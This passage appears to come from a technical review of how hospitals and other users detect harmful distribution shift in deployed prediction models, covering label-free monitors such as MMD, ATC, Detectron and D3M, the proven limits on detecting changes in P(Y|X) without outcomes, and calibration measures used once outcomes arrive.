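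The researchers' case for monitoring inputs depends on what a hospital knows about outcomes. If outcome labels are late or expensive, an alarm can show when they are worth paying for. If staff label a fixed sample each month, an alarm can show that the sample no longer resembles the hospital's patients. In an example adapted from theirs, a hospital accepts up to 10% false alerts. The false-alert rate is 8% for men and 20% for women. Each month staff check 90 alerts for men and 10 for women, matching the hospital's patient mix, and find a combined rate of 9.2%. If the mix reverses, the true rate rises to 18.8%, but the same checks still give 9.2%.

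Software-generated labels need a similar check, because a change in the patients can also affect the software. Kore and colleagues accept that input monitoring adds nothing to safety when labels are prompt and perfect, though it may help explain a drop in performance.

Whether a test detects a shift also depends on things that have little to do with harm. To simulate shifts, the researchers replaced part of a sample with patients from a single group. With 4,000 images in each sample, replacing 5% with patients aged 18 to 35 was enough to trigger the combined test, but it took 30% for patients over 65. This may be partly because the younger group made up only 6% of the total, so the 5% replacement nearly doubled its share. But rarity can't be the whole explanation, because the test was better at detecting extra inpatients, the most common type of patient, than extra outpatients.

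Sample size mattered at least as much. With 500 images per sample, no simulated increase in the share of men was significant, even when images of men replaced half the sample. With 4,000 images, the increase was significant only once they replaced 40% of the sample, which would raise the share of men from 50% to 70% if half the patients were men to begin with. A small hospital could need months to take 4,000 chest X-rays.

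### Changes that a model ignores

A test can detect a change that has no effect on a model's predictions, and Badea and colleagues found an exact way to produce such changes. A neural network for images first turns each image into an internal representation, which in their two chest X-ray models is a list of 1,024 numbers. The last layer then computes each output as a weighted sum of those numbers. If an output were 2a + b, for example, raising a by 1 and lowering b by 2 would change the representation but not the output.

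The outputs are z = Wh + c, where h is the representation, W holds the weights and c is a constant. If Wδ = 0, adding δ to h doesn't change any output. These models had few outputs, so 1,013 of the representation's 1,024 dimensions had no effect on any of them.

The researchers added changes of this kind to the representations of 2,000 images, in three sizes for each of the two models. The outputs stayed the same to about 13 decimal places. An MMD test on the representations raised an alarm for all six changes, while an MMD test on the outputs raised none. The six alarms correctly indicated that the representations had changed, but the changes had no meaningful effect on the predictions. Measured by MMD, the changes were within the range that ordinary alterations to the images produced.

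The representation monitor can miss changes, including some that the output monitor detects. It summarised the 1,024 numbers by 64 principal components, and it missed all six changes in a further set that lay outside those components. In a follow-up with two newer networks, the researchers made six changes that deliberately moved the outputs. The output monitor detected the four larger ones, which also made the forecasts less accurate, while the representation monitor detected none.

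### Which alarms go with harm?

Badea and colleagues also altered the images themselves, using ten kinds of alteration, such as brightness, blur and rotation, each at three strengths. With samples of 200 images, the representation monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%. On unaltered images, both raised alarms only 3% to 7% of the time.

They measured harm mainly by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (counted as 1 or 0), for which lower is better. To test how well each label-free signal could predict harm, they fitted the relation between the two on nine kinds of alteration in one model, then used it to predict the harm from the tenth kind in the other model. The table gives the prediction error divided by the error from guessing the average harm of the other nine kinds, so a value below 1 is better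 than guessing.

| Signal | Predicting a worse Brier score | Predicting a lower AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Change in average predicted probabilities | 0.46 | 1.63 |
| MMD on predicted probabilities | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| Change in average representation | 1.04 | 0.60 |
| MMD on representation | 1.11 | 0.57 |

The change in average predicted probabilities was the best signal for the Brier score but did much worse than guessing for the AUROC. The representation did well for the AUROC but was no better than guessing for the Brier score. One reason is that raising all the forecasts for a finding can worsen the Brier score without changing the AUROC. Some alterations even helped, with calibration error falling in 22 of the 60 combinations of model and alteration.

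The rankings need some caution because both models fell short of the average AUROC of 0.75 that the study's protocol required, scoring 0.733 and 0.714. The protocol had no plan for this, so the researchers kept the models and narrowed their claims. The result about changes that leave every output unchanged follows from algebra, so it doesn't depend on the model's quality. It also held in the two newer networks, which scored 0.765 and 0.772. The ranking of signals could easily differ in a better model. In the newer networks, the average predicted probability was again the best predictor of a worse Brier score, but the representation signals also did better than chance. The AUROC column is also a secondary analysis, without significance tests.

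Nguyen and colleagues compared alarms with measured accuracy on 14 datasets of real and benchmark shifts, including income, credit and medical records. They classed the seven shifts that lowered accuracy by more than 4.8 percentage points as harmful and the other seven as benign. On average, MMD raised an alarm for 94% of batches from the harmful shifts and 83% of batches from the benign ones. On one income dataset, it raised an alarm for every batch even though accuracy had risen by 9.4 points. With equal numbers of batches from each dataset, 53% of MMD's alarms would come from harmful shifts, barely more than the 50% expected without any test. A test on the model's predicted probabilities did somewhat better, raising alarms for 88% of harmful batches and 53% of benign ones.

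Their own monitor briefly retrains the model's last layers to contradict its original predictions on new data while still getting a labelled reference sample right. This tends to be easier when the new data differ from the old in ways that affect the model. On the better of the two models they tried, the monitor raised alarms for 95% of harmful batches and 43% of benign ones, including every batch from two of the benign shifts. They tuned it for these results with examples of the shifts it was meant to find, which a hospital wouldn't have, though they report similar average detection with fixed settings.

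Engineers at Meta had the same problem in production. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (2023) describes about a month of data from each of two Instagram recommendation pipelines, both with at least 20,000 features. The researchers compared data alarms with the days when the model's error or calibration worsened, or clicks fell, by more than a set amount. KS tests and other standard checks gave many false alarms, because with that many features at least one looks odd almost every day.

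They grouped correlated features and raised an alarm only when a whole group looked abnormal compared with earlier days without failures. In the pipeline with fewer failures, which is the more typical one, alarms sensitive enough to catch 90% of failures were correct about twice as often as those of other methods at two of the three severity levels. So a data monitor can get better at picking out harmful changes, but this team had a record of past failures to work with.

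Changes in the input distribution, P(X), can still make a model worse. *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning* (2022) reports that such changes on their own significantly lowered accuracy in nearly every combination of model and benchmark dataset. The effect may be smaller outside such benchmarks. Vaquet and Hinder (2026), in *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?*, cite a later evaluation in which shifts in real-world datasets raised the models' error only slightly.

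### Harm in one group of patients

An overall figure can also hide harm to particular patients. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, studied 143,049 patients on the general medicine wards of seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and 2020. Every 24 hours, a neural network used laboratory tests, transfusions, imaging reports and administrative data to predict whether each patient would die in hospital within two weeks. Their monitoring pipeline works like this:

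1. Choose a reference group and a comparison group, such as patients at community and academic hospitals, or patients before and after a change in a laboratory test.
2. Train the model on the reference group and run it on patients from both groups.
3. Compare the two sets of outputs with MMD, using larger and larger samples.
4. To follow changes over time, repeat the comparison every day on the latest 14 days of data.

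They chose this combination because it performed best on simulated changes, such as added noise and swapped features.

The pipeline detected shifts for patients under 65 and for patients who came from nursing homes or other acute-care hospitals. It detected a shift when a model moved from community to academic hospitals, but not in the other direction. At one hospital, it detected changes in how often doctors ordered two blood tests, BNP (a marker of heart failure) and D-dimer (a marker of blood clots). It found no shift between men and women. It also found no shift for the pandemic as a whole, but the 14-day comparison detected one in April 2020, during the first wave.

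Two hospitals switched to high-sensitivity troponin tests in 2015, and this triggered no alarm either, although Finlayson and colleagues had given such a switch as an example of a dangerous shift. The model may have made little use of troponin, or its forecasts may have become less accurate while keeping the same distribution, which a test on outputs would miss.

The test flagged a shift at p < 0.05 without using outcomes. The researchers then used outcomes to check performance, and report that the detected shifts lowered the AUROC, the AUPRC or both. (The AUPRC, or area under the precision-recall curve, summarises what share of a model's alerts are correct as its alert threshold varies, and is useful for rare outcomes.) That check is the basis for the word "harmful" in the study's title, but the researchers don't say how large a fall would count as harm. The two measures can also move in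 opposite directions. When a model moved from community to academic hospitals, its AUROC for patients under 65 rose by 0.07 while its AUPRC fell by 0.26. For patients aged 65 or over, the AUROC fell by 0.05.

The AUROC fell most in particular diagnosis groups. After the changes in blood testing, it fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease. After the BNP change, it fell by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system, enough to lower an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.54. These figures probably exaggerate the damage, because among many diagnosis groups some will show a large fall by chance, and several of these groups were small. The study's margins of error come from training the model five times with different starting weights, so they leave out chance variation between patients. Still, a hospital that checked only the overall AUROC after an alarm could miss a serious fall for some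 patients.

### Does retraining after an alarm help?

Subasri and colleagues also simulated 18 months of use, from March 2019 to August 2020, in which a detected shift triggered a model update. This worked better than updating at fixed intervals or never updating. The best settings were an updating interval of 120 days, training data from the previous 60 days, a threshold of p < 0.01 and samples of 1,000 hospital stays for the test.

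The reported AUROC gain of 0.44 over the model without updates during the pandemic is hard to believe. An AUROC can't exceed 1, so the old model would have had to score 0.56 or less, close to guessing. Yet on data from 2019 and 2020, the researchers report AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.87 for the diagnosis groups they single out as best and worst. The figure may be a misprint. Updating plausibly helped, but it's unclear how much. The researchers also seem to have chosen the settings on the same 18 months in which they measured the gain, which would make it look larger than it is. The comparison with updating at fixed intervals is a better test of the alarm, because almost any retraining might help an outdated model.

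Even a correct alarm can trigger an update that makes a model worse. Vaquet and Hinder generated 500 artificial data streams of each of four types. Each stream had 1,000 cases and one abrupt change in P(Y|X) near the middle. The models learned continuously and restarted from scratch after an alarm. When the change was severe, so that many old answers became wrong, restarting reduced the error. When it was mild, models made more errors on streams with a correct alarm than on streams without one, because restarting discarded what the models had learned, most of which was still valid. The error also rose with the number of false alarms in 26 of 36 combinations of data, model and detector, and fell in only two.

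Retraining from scratch is more drastic than the updates in Toronto, so a gentler update would presumably do less damage. But retraining requires recent outcomes, and a hospital that has them can first use them to check whether the model has got worse, instead of retraining automatically.

### When to collect labels and when to stop the model

If both hospitals in Guan and Zhou's study had switched off the tumour model because the images had changed, one would have avoided a large fall in performance, but the other would have lost a model that was working slightly better than before. An alarm about inputs alone is therefore a reason to collect labels and look for a cause, such as a new scanner, a software update or a different mix of patients. Badea and colleagues recommend much the same for an alarm about the representation when the outputs haven't changed. Before recalibrating or withdrawing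 a model, they would require a signal linked to the outputs, confirmation from delayed labels, or a rule that the hospital set in advance.

The labels should come from the new mix of patients, with enough from each important group to check it separately. If a model's accuracy is 84%, a random sample of 200 labelled cases estimates it to within about 5 points. That would probably be enough to detect a fall of 10 points, but not the 4-point fall that older patients caused in the earlier example. Estimating accuracy to within 2 points takes about 1,300 cases.

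If staff trace the alarm to a fault that gives the model false information about patients, such as a failed match that fills missing records with zeros, they can stop using the model for the affected cases right away, until someone repairs the fault. If only one scanner or data source has failed, the model can keep running on the rest. After a real change in the patients or the equipment, the right repair depends on the type of shift, as Roschewitz and colleagues stress, so it helps to identify the cause before retraining.

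The difficult case is an alarm with no known cause and labels that are weeks away. Let p be the probability that the model has become harmful, L the harm from leaving a harmful model on until the labels arrive, and B the benefit lost by pausing a sound one for the same time. Pausing is better on average if

p × L > (1 − p) × B, or equivalently p > B / (B + L)

If leaving a harmful model on would do four times as much damage as pausing a sound one (L = 4B), a hospital should pause once p exceeds 20%. If the model helps only modestly and doctors usually catch its mistakes, L might be a quarter of B, which raises the threshold to 80%. An alarm barely changes p when the test raises alarms for benign shifts nearly as often as for harmful ones, so for most models an alarm from such a test won't justify a pause on its own.

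## What can a monitor not see without fresh outcomes?

A label-free monitor uses inputs, predictions and operational signals but no outcomes. It can't detect a change in P(Y|X) that leaves all of those unchanged, whatever test it runs and however many cases it sees. When fever stopped predicting sepsis on the invented ward, no alarm would have prompted staff to investigate. The same can happen to a model with thousands of inputs.

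### Two worlds that look alike

Suppose a clinic sees 1,000 patients a month. A model scores half of them at a 20% risk of some complication and the other half at 5%. In one scenario, both figures are right. In a second, the true risk for the patients scored at 20% has risen to 40%, and nothing else is different.

| | First world | Second world |
|---|---|---|
| Patients scored at 20% | 500 | 500 |
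| Patients scored at 5% | 500 | 500 |
| Complications forecast | 125 | 125 |
| Complications that occur | 125 | 225 |
| Accuracy (scores below 50% count as "no") | 87.5% | 77.5% |

If the clinic gives preventive treatment to anyone whose risk exceeds 30%, it should now treat 500 patients a month, and it treats none. The proof that no label-free test can notice this takes three steps:

1. Let Z be everything the monitor records apart from new outcomes. The patients and the model are the same in both worlds, so Z has the same distribution in both.
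2. Any statistic T that the monitor calculates from Z therefore also has the same distribution in both.
3. The monitor raises an alarm when T falls in some range R that the team fixed beforehand. So P(T in R) is the same in both worlds, and in the first world it is the false-alarm rate.

A test with a 5% false-alarm rate will detect the failure 5% of the time, by chance, and more patients or a better statistic won't raise that rate. Similarly, any method that estimates accuracy from Z will give the same answer, on average, in both worlds, so its average estimate must be wrong by at least 5 points in one of them.

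Operational signals help only if whatever raised the risk also affected them, for example by prompting a notice that the laboratory had changed a test. Then Z differs between the worlds and the proof no longer applies. Outcomes would reveal the failure if the clinic used them to check calibration. But the AUROC rises from 0.67 to 0.75, because the higher-scored group now stands out more clearly from the rest.

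Hinder and colleagues describe the same limit in terms of time. P(Y|X) stays the same over time exactly when the outcome is independent of the date, given the inputs. Checking this requires outcomes from both periods.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove a matching result about accuracy. A team that knows the old joint distribution and the new P(X) perfectly can work out the new accuracy of an arbitrary classifier if and only if the team's assumptions leave exactly one possible new P(Y|X).

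P(X) and P(Y|X) together determine how often any classifier is right, so a team that knows both can calculate a classifier's accuracy. Conversely, if two versions of P(Y|X) remain possible, there is a classifier whose accuracy the team cannot determine. It predicts "no complication" wherever the first version gives a higher risk than the second, and "complication" wherever the first gives a lower risk. This classifier makes more mistakes under the first version than under the second, and the team cannot tell which version is true.

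For the same new inputs, assuming covariate shift implies one relationship between inputs and outcomes, and assuming label shift usually implies a different one. Since the inputs can't show which shift has occurred, Garg and colleagues conclude that no single method of estimating accuracy can be right under both. Every label-free estimate of accuracy therefore relies on an assumption about the shift, whether or not its developers state it.

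Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, tested this on 1.37 million loans from the lender Lending Club, covering 11 years. The study artificially damaged the data and tracked four measures that don't need labels: the population stability index (PSI) of the scores, the PSI of the features, the uncertainty of the predictions and the distribution of the model's confidence. Altering the inputs raised the feature PSI by up to 1.84, far above the customary action level of 0.25. Altering only P(Y|X), the relationship between inputs and outcomes, did not change any of the measures at all in any time window. This result was almost inevitable because changing the recorded outcomes leaves inputs and scores untouched, and Solozobov presents it as a check on the structure of the problem. The limitation matters in lending because, according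 to the paper, labels for consumer credit take 12 to 36 months to arrive.

### Estimating accuracy from the model's confidence

Several methods do estimate accuracy without outcomes, and some do it well on benchmarks. What differs between them is what they assume about P(Y|X).

The simplest method averages the model's own confidence. If a model is on average 85% sure of its answers, the estimate is 85% accuracy. That is right if the model is calibrated on the new data, which is more or less what the team was trying to find out. Garg and colleagues propose a variant, average thresholded confidence (ATC), that doesn't need calibrated probabilities:

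1. Run the model on labelled reference cases that it wasn't trained on, and note its error rate. Say it is 10%.
2. Find the confidence level below which 10% of those cases fall. Say it is 0.62.
3. On new cases, take the share below 0.62 as the estimated error rate. If it is 18%, the estimated accuracy is 82%.

ATC's error estimate can be accurate even if the model gets some cases below the threshold right, as long as it gets an equal number above the threshold wrong. The threshold is chosen so that these two numbers match on the reference data, and ATC assumes that they still match after the shift.

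Garg and colleagues tested this on images and text, after calibrating each model on its original data. The table gives the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points. The middle column shows another label-free method, which trains two copies of a model and estimates the error rate by how often they disagree.

| New data | Average confidence | Two models' disagreement | ATC |
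|---|---|---|---|
| Re-collected or redrawn ImageNet pictures | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Animals, familiar subtypes | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Animals, subtypes absent from training | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Objects, subtypes absent from training | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

An error of 1 to 3 points is small enough to be useful, but an error of 11 or 18 points is too large. The larger errors occurred when the model was given kinds of things that were absent from its training data, which is when a monitor would be most useful. ATC was still the best of the methods in those cases.

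The researchers also built a toy problem to find out when ATC works. Its classifier relies partly on an informative feature and partly on a misleading one that merely tends to accompany the right answer. ATC estimates accuracy correctly however much the misleading feature's link to the answer changes, but it overestimates accuracy if the informative feature's range shrinks. In the invented clinic, ATC fails completely because the scores are the same in both worlds, so its estimate is also the same.

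### Predicting the model's mistakes

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) train a second model to predict the first model's errors. This can be easier than the original task because errors often cluster in particular groups of cases, and the second model only has to learn which groups.

The second model doesn't have to predict error well, as long as it flags cases with large errors more often than the rest. The researchers use labelled data to set the cut-offs for a flag and for a "large" error, so that at most 20% of flagged cases are fine and the flags catch as many large errors as possible. In their tests, the second models explained less than 30% of the variation in error, but their flags caught between 40% and 90% of the large errors.

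After deployment, the monitor tracks the share of cases that are flagged. Suppose that 10% of reference cases are flagged: 8% have large errors and 2% are fine. Later, the flagged share rises to 19%. If false flags still make up no more than 2% of all cases, at least 17% of cases have large errors, about twice the old 8%. The monitor subtracts a margin for sampling error from this estimate and raises an alarm if the result is still too high. The margins hold at all times simultaneously, so a team can check after each new case without pushing the false-alarm rate above its chosen limit.

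The guarantee holds only if flagged cases that are actually fine become no more common than they were in the reference data. Amoukou and colleagues found that this condition held in about half of the shifts they tested, and where it failed, the excess was often under one percentage point. The excess could be larger in other settings. Suppose the second model has learned that the first does badly on images from one old scanner, and the hospital then repairs the scanner and sends more patients to it. The flags would increase while the errors fell, and the monitor would raise a false alarm.

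Even when the assumption holds, it only limits false alarms. Nothing guarantees that the monitor will detect a failure, because the second model receives inputs but never outcomes. If outcomes become harder to predict for unflagged patients, those patients remain unflagged.

On simulated shifts in four datasets, the monitor detected 83% of the shifts that the same method would have flagged with real outcomes, and 11% of its alarms were false. A more realistic test used US census data. For each state, the researchers trained a model on data from 2014 to predict whether a person earned over $50,000, then applied it to the other states and Puerto Rico over five years. The monitor detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and only 2% of its alarms were false. Any rise in error counted as harmful, so some of the missed shifts were probably trivial. Others may have been changes in P(Y|X), which a monitor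 of inputs can't detect. For example, the same job and education plausibly go with different pay in different states.

### Looking for rival models that disagree

Old data show what a model should predict only for cases like those in the data. On other cases, two models that fit the old data equally well can give opposite predictions. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) uses this fact in a monitor called Detectron. It trains other models to match the deployed model's predictions on the original data but differ from them on the new cases. If these models can be trained to differ much more often on new cases than on unseen cases from the original distribution, Detectron raises an alarm, because the old data don't determine the right answers for the new cases.

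A monitor that treats possible disagreement with another model as a sign of probable error can raise an alarm about a model that makes no mistakes. Amoukou and colleagues give an example in which the data move to a region where a perfect classifier is still always right. Another model fits the old data equally well but gives wrong answers in the new region, and the monitor raises an alarm because the two models disagree there.

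False alarms were also common when they ran Detectron on a US health survey with simulated shifts. With 2,000 cases or more, it detected at least 96% of the harmful shifts, but about 60% of its alarms were false. Their own method detected 40% to 74% of the harmful shifts, and 2% to 4% of its alarms were false. With batches of 100 cases that hadn't shifted, Detectron raised an alarm in 1,126 of 1,700 runs. That is far more than any usual significance level allows, so the set-up may have been faulty as well as the method.

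Detectron needs the training data at every check and has to train new models each time, which is awkward for a hospital with large models and private records. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, avoid both with a monitor called D3M (Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring). It works in three steps:

1. **Train.** Give the network a last layer that produces a range of plausible scores for each case instead of a single score. The model's official prediction is the class with the highest average probability over that range.
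2. **Calibrate.** Take a batch of held-out cases, without labels. For each case, draw one score from its range, turn it into probabilities and draw a class from them. Record how often the drawn classes differ from the official predictions. Do this 5,000 times and keep the highest rate of disagreement. Then repeat the whole procedure on 1,000 random batches to find out how high this maximum normally gets.
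3. **Deploy.** Calculate the same maximum for a batch of new cases. With a significance level of 10%, raise an alarm if it reaches the top tenth of the stored values.

If, for example, nine in ten stored values are below 26% and a new batch reaches 34%, the monitor raises an alarm. Because D3M draws classes from the model's own probabilities, a case changes class often when those probabilities are spread across classes and hardly ever when one class has nearly all of the probability. The statistic therefore largely measures confidence, and disagreement will be very low when the model is confidently wrong.

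The researchers tested D3M on three benchmarks where the model is known to perform worse: heart-disease patients from new hospitals, a re-collected version of the CIFAR-10 photographs, and tissue slides from a new hospital. The table gives the share of batches in which each monitor raised an alarm, by batch size.

| | D3M, 10 cases | D3M, 50 | D3M, 200 | Detectron, 10 | Detectron, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
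| Heart disease | 38% | 69% | 99% | 24% | 82% |
| Photographs | 40% | 74% | 99% | 37% | 83% |
| Tissue slides | 89% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 96% |

D3M did about as well as Detectron with much less computation once deployed, and with 200 cases it missed almost nothing. But its results varied a lot between training runs, with a standard deviation of 33 points for heart disease with 50 cases.

The researchers counted only runs with a false-alarm rate below 10% on unchanged data, and they kept going until they had ten. That is defensible, since a hospital could run the same check before deployment and retrain if necessary. But they also chose D3M's settings partly by how well those settings detected these same shifts, which a hospital couldn't do. All three shifts are harmful, so the benchmarks can't show whether D3M avoids raising an alarm when a shift is harmless.

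Nguyen, Shui and colleagues tested D3M on records of over 200,000 patients from seven hospitals. They used patients from before 2018 to train a model that predicts death within 14 days, then ran it on each half-year up to the end of 2021. The model's performance barely fell, and D3M raised few alarms at a 5% significance level, fewer than the methods they compared it with. This is the most encouraging result in the paper because the period includes the pandemic, and the death rate rose from 3.5% in late 2019 to 4.5% in early 2020.

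They then trained the model on adults aged 18 to 52 and gradually replaced the test patients with people over 85. Performance dropped substantially and D3M detected it, but so did every other method. The death rate is under 1% in the younger group and nearly 8% in the older one, so this wasn't a hard test. (An appendix labels the two shifts the other way round as to which was harmful, apparently by mistake.)

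### What D3M's guarantee covers

The paper also gives a mathematical guarantee for an idealised D3M that searches every rival model accurate on the old data. The guarantee assumes that the right answer for any given input is the same before and after deployment, which rules out concept shift. Under that assumption, if the deployed model has got worse, the search will include a rival that exposes the decline, provided the true rule is among the models considered. The true rule is such a rival because it is accurate on the old data and disagrees with the deployed model more often on the new data than on the old.

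The guarantee also needs the reverse, that more disagreement means worse performance, but the proof of this has a gap. It requires the rate of disagreement to rise by at least 2(κ + ε), where ε is the error rate on the old data and κ is an upper limit on the total variation distance between the old and new inputs (the largest difference in the probability the two distributions give to any event). Disagreement between the two models is itself an event, so its probability can't rise by more than κ, and the condition is impossible to meet if the inputs have changed at all. The proof therefore guarantees against false alarms only on shifts where no accurate rival disagrees more than before. It leaves out some shifts that don't change accuracy, including the one in Amoukou and colleagues' example of a perfect classifier.

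The paper describes another failure, which can occur when the deployed model was poorly trained. Rival models may then disagree with it as much on the old data as on the new. When they do, the disagreement on new data doesn't stand out, and the chance of detecting a harmful shift is of the same order as the false-alarm rate, no matter how large the batch is.

In the invented clinic, D3M at a significance level of 10% would raise an alarm for about 10% of batches in each of the two worlds, as the proof requires.

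### Does a changed relation usually show in the inputs?

A defender of label-free monitoring can accept all of this and reply that the second world is artificial. In practice, whatever changes the relation between inputs and outcomes tends to change the inputs too. A new disease, for example, brings different patients to the hospital and also changes what familiar symptoms indicate.

Sethi and Kantardzic (2017), in *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data*, monitor a classifier without labels by tracking how many cases fall in the uncertain zone around its decision boundary. A well-trained classifier leaves few cases there, so a change in the number suggests that the boundary may no longer be in the right place. They describe this as tracking P(Y|X) "vicariously". Their aim is to reduce the cost of labeling. They calculate that checking for hate speech in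 just 0.5% of the 500 million tweets posted each day would cost $50,000 a day.

One can work out when the reply is right. Suppose that the clinic's patients with a 20% score really come in two sorts. Those with a certain infection have a 60% risk and the rest have a 10% risk. When a fifth of them are infected, the average risk is

0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10% = 20%

and when three fifths are infected it is

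0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 10% = 40%

The infection isn't recorded, so the change looks like concept shift. If it were recorded, the change would be covariate shift, which a monitor could detect. If the infection causes a cough, a monitor that tracks coughs will detect a change even if the model doesn't use them, so it makes sense to monitor more than the model's inputs. But if nothing on record is related to the infection, the monitor can't detect the change, as in the second world. Other causes, such as a better treatment or a new definition of the outcome, may not change the patients' characteristics at all.

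The evidence for the reply is mixed. Sethi and Kantardzic report that their monitor performed about as well as one that had every label, and raised far fewer false alarms than tests on the features. However, they had introduced the drift themselves in six of their ten datasets. The other four came from cybersecurity, where attackers who change tactics usually change what they send. Of the monitors described earlier, MMD detected the arrival of COVID-19 in the Ontario chest X-rays, but the Toronto pipeline raised no alarm when two hospitals changed their troponin test.

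*Time to Retrain?* (Pham, Premkumar and colleagues, 2024), a study with the telecoms company Ericsson, argues that many detectors advertised for concept drift monitor only P(X), and that P(X) and P(Y|X) don't necessarily change together. Lukats and colleagues (2024) compared fully unsupervised detectors on real data streams. According to Solozobov, they concluded that such detectors can't find a change in P(Y|X) unless the inputs change as well.

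How often P(Y|X) changes seems to depend on the kind of data. In a benchmark of tabular datasets, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that these changes were the most common natural shift. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) notes that research has focused on changes in inputs, the main kind of shift in image and language data. It adds that old tabular cases may reveal little about new ones, partly because relevant variables are missing from the data.

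This should lower confidence in the benchmark results above. A photograph of a dog still shows a dog when the camera changes, so P(Y|X) stays nearly fixed and methods that assume this do well. ATC's errors of 1 to 3 points were measured on images like these. In tabular data such as hospital records and loan applications, the same entries can mean a different risk a year later. Of these experiments, the census test is closest to that situation, and the label-free monitor caught about half of the harmful shifts in it.

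Even when the inputs and P(Y|X) change together, an alarm reveals only the change in inputs. Solozobov's loan experiment included one version of the data with altered inputs and another with the same altered inputs plus altered outcomes. Label-free measures must give the same readings on both, although the model fares worse on the second. The size of the input change therefore doesn't show how far P(Y|X) has moved.

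A small number of outcomes can be enough to tell the two worlds apart. Pham and colleagues ask experts to label at most 1% of recent cases. In the clinic, 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% would have about 20 complications in the first world and about 40 in the second, so their outcomes would almost settle which world the clinic is in.

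## How are calibration and accuracy tracked once outcomes arrive?

In the hypothetical clinic, no monitor that works without outcomes could detect that patients with a predicted risk of 20% now had a true risk of 40%. Once outcomes arrive, comparing the number of predicted and actual complications is enough to detect the change, since the model forecast 125 and 225 occurred.

The observed-to-expected ratio (O:E) divides the number of events by the sum of the model's forecasts. Here it is 225/125 = 1.8. A ratio above 1 means the model underestimates risk on average, and a ratio below 1 means it overestimates risk.

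The ratio checks only the average. To find out whether high and low forecasts are both right, statisticians fit a line on the scale of log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)):

log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds of the forecast

The calibration slope is b, and it should be 1. As *Perioperative risk scores* explains, a slope below 1 means the forecasts are too extreme (high ones too high, low ones too low), and a slope above 1 means they are not extreme enough. The calibration intercept is the value of a when b is fixed at 1. It should be 0, and a positive value means more events occurred than were forecast.

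The table applies these measures to three failures. The first is the label shift on the invented ward, where sepsis became rarer. The second is the doubling of risk at the clinic. In the third, the true risks of the clinic's two groups have moved closer together, from 20% and 5% to 15% and 10%.

| | Sepsis becomes rarer | High scorers' risk doubles | Groups become more alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events forecast | 208 | 125 | 125 |
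| Events that occur | 100 | 225 | 125 |
| O:E | 0.48 | 1.80 | 1.00 |
| Calibration intercept | −1.10 | 0.76 | 0 |
| Calibration slope | 1.00 | 1.63 | 0.30 |
| Brier score, before and after | 0.135, 0.094 | 0.104, 0.164 | 0.104, 0.111 |
| AUROC, before and after | 0.78, 0.78 | 0.67, 0.75 | 0.67, 0.56 |

Label shift multiplies every patient's odds by the same factor, which changes the calibration intercept but not the slope. In the third failure, the errors cancel, so the observed-to-expected (O:E) ratio and the intercept look perfect even though the slope drops sharply.

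The Brier score, for which lower is better, is the easiest of these measures to misread. It improved when sepsis became rarer, even though calibration got worse, because rare events are easier to predict well on average. When the high scorers' risk doubled from 20% to 40%, the score rose by 0.060, but only 0.020 of that came from miscalibrated forecasts. The other 0.040 arose because an event with a 40% chance is harder to predict than one with a 20% chance, and recalibrating the model would not remove it.

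### Calibration drifts while ranking holds

The finding that calibration tends to decay while discrimination holds comes mainly from work on US veterans. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (Davis, 2017) compared seven regression and machine-learning methods on national records from the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). The models predicted hospital-acquired kidney injury and death within 30 days of admission. All seven kept their discrimination but became less well calibrated, though random forests and neural networks drifted less than the regressions.

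The kidney-injury models were trained on admissions from 2003 and applied to later patients up to 2012. According to *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, their AUROC stayed at roughly 0.75 while they increasingly overestimated risk. Over the same years, the rate of kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%, and the patient population became older and more likely to have cancer or diabetes.

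The same article describes a larger drift in EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death in hospital after heart surgery. In records of 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland, observed mortality was 4.1% in 2001, against an average forecast of 5.6%. By 2011, mortality had fallen to 2.8% and the average forecast had risen to 7.6%, so O:E had halved from 0.73 to 0.37. Apparently, surgery was getting safer while the model scored patients as riskier. A hospital with twice the national death rate would still have had fewer deaths than EuroSCORE predicted, which matters if anyone uses the model to judge hospitals.

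This pattern makes sense if care improves for everyone at once, because every patient's risk falls and the forecasts become too high, but the ranking of patients hardly changes. It can also occur between places. *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* reports that a thyroid cancer model kept an AUROC close to 0.90 when tested on patients from elsewhere, but its calibration slope was 0.304 and its observed-to-expected (O:E) ratio was 0.613.

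Whether calibration drift matters depends on how people use the forecasts. If a clinic calls in the 50 patients with the highest scores, it needs only the ranking. If it treats everyone above a 10% risk, poor calibration makes it treat too many or too few people. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* found stable AUROCs and some calibration drift in models of delirium and sepsis, but the drift didn't change the models' estimated usefulness for clinical decisions. A calibration alarm therefore doesn't by itself show that any decision would change.

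### How long a control chart takes

A control chart plots a statistic over time and raises an alarm when the statistic crosses a limit, usually three standard deviations ("three sigma") from the expected value.

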